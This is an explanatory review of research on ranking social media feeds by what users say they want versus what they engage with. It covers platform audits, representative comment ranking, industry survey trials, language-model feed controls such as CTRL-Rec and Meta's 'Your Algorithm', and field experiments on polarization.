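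In a laboratory experiment, people chose between films that strangers had recommended, and favoured recommenders from their own group more when they were rushed. Agan and colleagues then audited Facebook, defining groups by race in the United States and by religion (Hindu or Muslim) in India. The News Feed ranked posts by out-group friends lower than posts by own-group friends, even after the researchers accounted for how much users said they wanted to see each post. The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know, which suggests new friends and learns from more deliberate choices. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that users' quicker choices caused the bias in the News Feed.

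Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side, unlike racial or religious bias, may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect will not remove it. People may also be more willing to admit avoiding political opponents than avoiding friends of another race. Agan and colleagues answer a similar concern by noting that their participants did not know the study was about discrimination. Another difference is that the Facebook posts came from friends, while many of the tweets came from strangers and public figures.

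### Guaranteeing groups a place

A platform can also require the list as a whole to include minority views, even if most readers would not ask for them. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to comment sections in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*. To see the problem they address, suppose 60 people approve of ten comments, another 40 approve of ten different ones, and the platform has room for ten. If it picks the comments with the most approvals, all ten come from the majority's list and the other 40 people see nothing they agree with.

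Their condition, justified representation, comes from voting theory. With n users and k places on the list, any group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same comment must have at least one member who approves of a comment on the list. In the example, the threshold is 100/10 = 10 people, so the 40 qualify. Replacing one majority comment with one of theirs is enough to represent them, and total approvals drop only from 600 to 580.

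This is a weak guarantee. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a stronger one, in which a group that agrees on enough ideas gets roughly its proportional share of the top places, wherever the list is cut off. That would give the minority about four of the ten.

Revel and colleagues measure what the platform gives up by the price of representation, which is the best total score without the condition divided by the best total score with it. The score can measure approvals, civility or anything else the platform wants to maximize. In general the price can be very high, and it has no upper limit if the score depends only on a comment's text. But if users fall into γ groups, each of which agrees on at least one comment, the price is at most k/(k − γ), where k is the number of places, because the platform can reserve one place for each group and fill the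 rest with the highest-scoring comments. With ten places and two groups, the price is at most 1.25, so the platform loses at most a fifth of the score.

The researchers tested this on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a service where participants answer questions and vote on each other's answers. When they picked the eight comments with the most approvals, 18% of participants approved of none of them. Requiring justified representation lowered this to 5%, and the original eight had on average 1.05 times as many approvals as the eight chosen under the requirement. When the researchers instead scored comments with a text classifier for qualities such as respect and reasoning, the top eight scored 1.18 times as high as the eight chosen under the requirement. The whole gap came from the approximate method used to build the lists, since the classifier's top eight already met the requirement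 for every question.

Nobody has shown these rankings to users, and the approvals were partly guesses, because each participant voted on only a few comments. A social media platform would probably have to infer approval from likes, which brings back the problem of inferring what users want from their engagement. The method also solves only part of the problem in the Twitter audit. It applies to a list that everyone sees, such as the comments under a news story, and doesn't stop a person's timeline from filling up with posts from their own side. A hostile comment can also satisfy the condition if enough people approve of it.

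### Newer evidence on the gap

The way researchers put the question may affect whether people ask for only their own side's posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 design a news feed for a fictional person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. They chose from 15 posts and explained their choices. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources and mixed the two political sides about as much as a feed ranked by engagement did. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers.

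That is encouraging, but the participants were deciding what would be good for someone else, using posts that the researchers had balanced politically. They could also consider the feed as a whole and ask for balance in writing, which a person can't do by answering yes or no to a single tweet. Four of the 20 produced something close to an engagement-based feed. Two did so on purpose, thinking like a company that wants to keep its users, and the other two did not know which sources were reliable.

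The study cannot show how common the gap between wants and behaviour is, because the researchers excluded people who did not have one. Their test for a gap was also lenient. Participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Anyone who engaged with a low-quality post but gave that type of content one coin or none counted as having a gap, even though one coin is only slightly less than the 1.25 each post would get in an equal split.

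A more recent audit, from after Twitter became X, looked at users' broader values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that people followed accounts that suited their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts from those accounts that suited them least. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed, and compared these with the values users said they held. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match was 0.30 for everything the followed accounts posted, but −0.15 for what the algorithm promoted.

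The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. These figures concern people's values in life rather than their preferences about posts, and someone who cares about kindness may still want to read about crime. The result is therefore consistent with the Twitter audit's finding that users wanted most of what they saw.

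Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well (0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), which fits the idea that people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This strengthens the doubt about Milli's notification model, which treated a reply as almost as good a sign of value as a favourite. But the evidence on replies is thin, because only 961 engagements, from 149 people, had value labels. Replies were 6.8% of engagements, which would be about 65 replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

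## Trials and industry experience: putting stated preferences into the ranking

People use platforms less when the platforms stop ranking by predicted engagement, which gives platforms a strong reason to keep doing it. This was one of the firmest conclusions of a one-day workshop that Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) wrote up in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Staff from seven large platforms took part, and Milli is one of the paper's ten authors. Much of what the platforms reported is private, but the paper adds public evidence where available.

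### The cost of a chronological feed

Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods. Those users spent much less time on the platform and came back less often, and the gap lasted for months or years. Published figures are consistent with this. In 2018, Facebook found that time spent fell by 3% in ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In a longer experiment around the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues (2023) found that time spent over three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. On Twitter, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

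Returning to an app is also a revealed preference, and it is harder to dismiss than an impulsive click because someone who finds a feed worthless can stop opening the app. But people also return out of habit, and these experiments don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. They compare a chronological feed with a platform's whole ranking system, which includes measures of quality as well as predicted clicks. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

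Two other experiments suggest that a platform can give up some engagement now and gain use later. Facebook removed several quality measures, including one for clickbait, from the ranking of a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had passed the comparison group's by three months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments that platforms use to decide on a launch typically run for one or two weeks. A test that short would probably have favoured the wrong choice in both cases.

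An item's quality score is the same for every user, so neither experiment tested stated preferences. The experiments do show that short-term engagement can mislead a company even about its own interests.

### Asking about single items

An item-level survey asks a user about one particular post or video, such as whether it was worth their time. The answers can contradict what people do. Meta found that some Facebook users like a post and then ask to see less. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys. A platform can show the question to users at random, so the answers don't over-represent its most active users the way likes do.

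But a platform gets answers about only a tiny fraction of what it shows, so it has to train a model to predict the rest. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Even these weak predictions help. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a platform that uses them to pick the best of 100 candidates can expect an answer half a standard deviation above average, compared with 2.5 standard deviations if the predictions were perfect. The stated-preference timeline in the Twitter audit did so well partly because the researchers had users' actual answers, and a platform relying on predictions would gain much less.

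The wording of the question also matters, so whoever picks it has a good deal of influence over what users appear to want. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and most people choose one of the top two options on a five-point scale. YouTube responded by offering mostly favourable options, up to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms try out wordings until the answers match quality measures they already have. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with misinformation.

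In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using these surveys in ranking improves retention. Meta has since published two tests. The first, in Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), used the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Meta's earlier rules predicted that a video would match a user's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the survey answers. Meta then gave videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and demoted those with low predicted interest. In a test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention, but gives no figure for it and no margins of error.

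In the second test, reported in *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues instead asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted who would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the answers and used it in ranking. The ranking system boosted a video if the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 76% and demoted it if the chance was below 38%. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Complaints improved more clearly, with reported content down 1.4% and "not interested" feedback down 2.6%.

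These tests show that a platform can use survey answers without losing engagement, at least over a short period. They give less evidence that users got more of what they want. In the first test, the better ratings came from the same kind of survey that the model had learned to predict. The question in the second test asks about behaviour the company wants. Someone who wishes they could stop watching celebrity feuds might honestly answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues also tried "worth your time" and the question about matching interests, but neither significantly improved the prediction of who would return. The best questions for predicting retention may therefore differ from the best questions for learning what someone values.

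### Controls that few people use

A platform can also let users change the feed themselves, with buttons such as "see less" or settings that block a topic. At most platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users used any control other than following accounts. Putting a control on every post helped, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold with techniques like this.

Low use of a setting doesn't mean people are happy with the default. When Meta tested a setting that hides like counts on Instagram, 0.72% of people turned it on. When it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Many people evidently keep the default, so neither figure measures how many prefer hidden counts.

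The few people who do use controls provide valuable information. In 2022, Facebook used rare negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict what each user would dislike. Ranking with these predictions raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. This partly supports Milli's idea of using a rare but clear behaviour to interpret common ones. But people also press such buttons strategically, for instance reporting posts to hide them from others, which would violate the assumption that nobody presses "See less often" on something they value.

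### A feed that takes written requests

Some of the workshop's participants thought a language model could make controls more useful by letting people ask for things that no fixed menu covers. They also doubted that users who ignore a button would write a sentence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) built such a control in *CTRL-Rec*. Milli and their former doctoral adviser, Anca Dragan, are co-authors.

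The user types a request, such as "funny and witty but not mean". An ordinary recommender can't use it directly, because it predicts what a person will do with a single item, while the request applies to many. The researchers therefore have a language model judge how well individual items would satisfy the request. Repeating this for every request would be far too slow on a platform with billions of items.

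To avoid that, they collect a large set of these judgements in advance and use them to train two faster models. One turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, f(u, r), and the other turns each item into a list of the same length, g(i). Such lists are called embeddings. Training adjusts both models until multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results comes close to the language model's judgement, v:

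v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

Training a fast model to imitate a slow one is called distillation. The platform can compute the items' lists beforehand, so a new request needs only one new list. The system then adds the result to the usual score:

score = engagement score + w × v(u, i, r)

Suppose the lists have only two entries, one for humour and one for meanness, and the request becomes (1, −1). Post A is very funny but cruel, (0.9, 0.8), so v = 0.1. Post B is a little less funny but kind, (0.7, 0.1), so v = 0.6. If A's engagement score is 0.64 and B's is 0.20, A still ranks first at w = 0.5, with a total of 0.69 to B's 0.50. At w = 1, B ranks first, with 0.80 to A's 0.74. Real embeddings are much longer, and their entries don't have such clear meanings.

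The calculation takes little compute, so a platform can use it when it first gathers candidates as well as when it orders them. Using it at that earlier stage addresses one limit of the Twitter audit, its small pool of tweets, because someone who asks for civil posts from the other side gains little if the system never retrieves any.

The term v is still a language model's estimate of what the user would think. If the model's classification of what counts as mean differs from the user's, the ranking uses the model's.

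### What 19 film fans can show

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on films, because public data on social media posts is rarely both large and up to date. They trained it on 220,000 judgements of invented requests. In a simulation, they tried to turn one user's recommendations into another's, first with filters for genre and decade and then with written requests as well. The requests closed 30–45% of the gap that the filters had left. However, the requests were written by a language model that had access to the target list and could revise its request up to three times.

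They then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight minutes with both the filters and written requests, in varying order. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Filters only | With written requests | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
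| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% | No |

Participants liked being able to describe a mood instead of a genre, and one kept her request vague because she wanted surprises. The largest gain was in how easily people could express what they wanted, which is unsurprising because the alternative was a pair of filters.

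The engagement result is much weaker than it sounds, because a study of 19 people could easily have missed a real fall. The study also measured engagement with a button marked "Interested", which is closer to a stated preference than to watching a film. Nor did the trial test much of a balance between the two kinds of preference. Carroll and colleagues combined each film's positions in the two rankings, which worked better than combining scores, and set w to 0.995. If the two weights add up to one, moving up one place in the request ranking counted as much as moving up 199 places in the engagement ranking, which makes the system close to a search engine with a slight lean towards the user's past taste.

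These results may not carry over to social media. A person choosing a film has usually thought about what they want, whereas a person scrolling often hasn't. Participants were given eight minutes to use the control, but on a real platform most people might never open it. They also didn't have to decide whether to keep asking for civil posts after a week of enjoying the angry ones more. Social media also has producers who would rewrite their posts to match popular requests, which a film catalogue does not.

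Meta now offers a similar control, "Your Algorithm", at a much larger scale. It lets people say in their own words what they want to see more or less of. Meta introduced it for Instagram's Reels in December 2025 and extended it to the rest of Instagram's recommendations in June 2026, according to Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*. It reached Facebook on 13 October 2026. In the announcement Sunil quotes, Meta calls it "an algorithm you can actually talk to" and promises that recommendations will change within the same session. Users can open it from the menu on every post, the kind of placement that increased the use of controls on other platforms.

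The feature resembles CTRL-Rec, and Milli works at Meta, but that doesn't show that one led to the other. Carroll and colleagues state that Meta had only an advisory role in their research. Sunil's report gives no figures on how many people use the feature or whether it makes them more satisfied. The Letterboxd study could not supply those figures either.

### Changing the content instead

In a talk at Yale in October 2025, *Intentionally Curated, Collectively Constrained*, Milli presented an alternative to engagement-based feeds. People would use CTRL-Rec to shape their own feeds within constraints set on behalf of the group, such as the rule that guarantees minority views a place in a ranked list.

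Several field experiments have tested whether changing people's feeds changes how they feel about their political opponents. In all of them, the researchers decided what to promote or demote instead of ranking posts by what users said they wanted, so the results are more relevant to the collective half of Milli's aim than to stated preferences.

Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed in 2020 and detected no effect on polarization. This counts against the idea that engagement-based ranking is a major cause of political hostility, at least over three months. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hostile posts, because a chronological feed changes many things at once.

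Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted those posts directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and used a language model to find political posts expressing attitudes such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. Feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. People who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first result. Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

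Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, which found more hostility in the engagement timeline. But Piccardi and colleagues could only compare posts that X's algorithm had already chosen, and a moderate post may have needed some other appeal to be chosen. Cunningham and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such comparisons.

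*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), by Stray, Baker and colleagues, is the largest of these experiments. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 SD. As part of this, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The evidence is modest because the effect on the index was barely statistically significant and the index was one of ten main outcomes, though the estimates for all five alternatives pointed the same way. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably made the effect smaller than it would be if a platform changed everyone's feed.

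Milli helped build one of the five, Diverse Approval. It replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. On its own, it had no significant effect on polarization, and it was the only one of the five that reduced time spent on X. The two that significantly reduced polarization were a feed that added news from reliable sources and one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones.

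Stray and colleagues also found that people's reported experiences became slightly worse (−0.038 SD) on an index that includes meaningful connections and learning something useful. Most of the decline came from the feed that added news and another that inserted posts challenging political stereotypes. A feed can therefore do some good for society while giving its users a little less of what they value, so researchers who replace engagement with their own judgement still need to ask users.

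### Preferences between chatbot answers

Milli has also worked on stated preferences outside feeds. Developers of language models often show people two or more answers to the same question, ask which they prefer, and train the model on the choices. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If all the answers offered reflect similar values, people with different values cannot express them through their choices, which limits what developers can learn.

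To address this, the researchers had a model produce deliberately varied answers, then asked people to choose among them. They used this method to build the Community Alignment Dataset, which contains almost 200,000 comparisons and is free for other developers to use.
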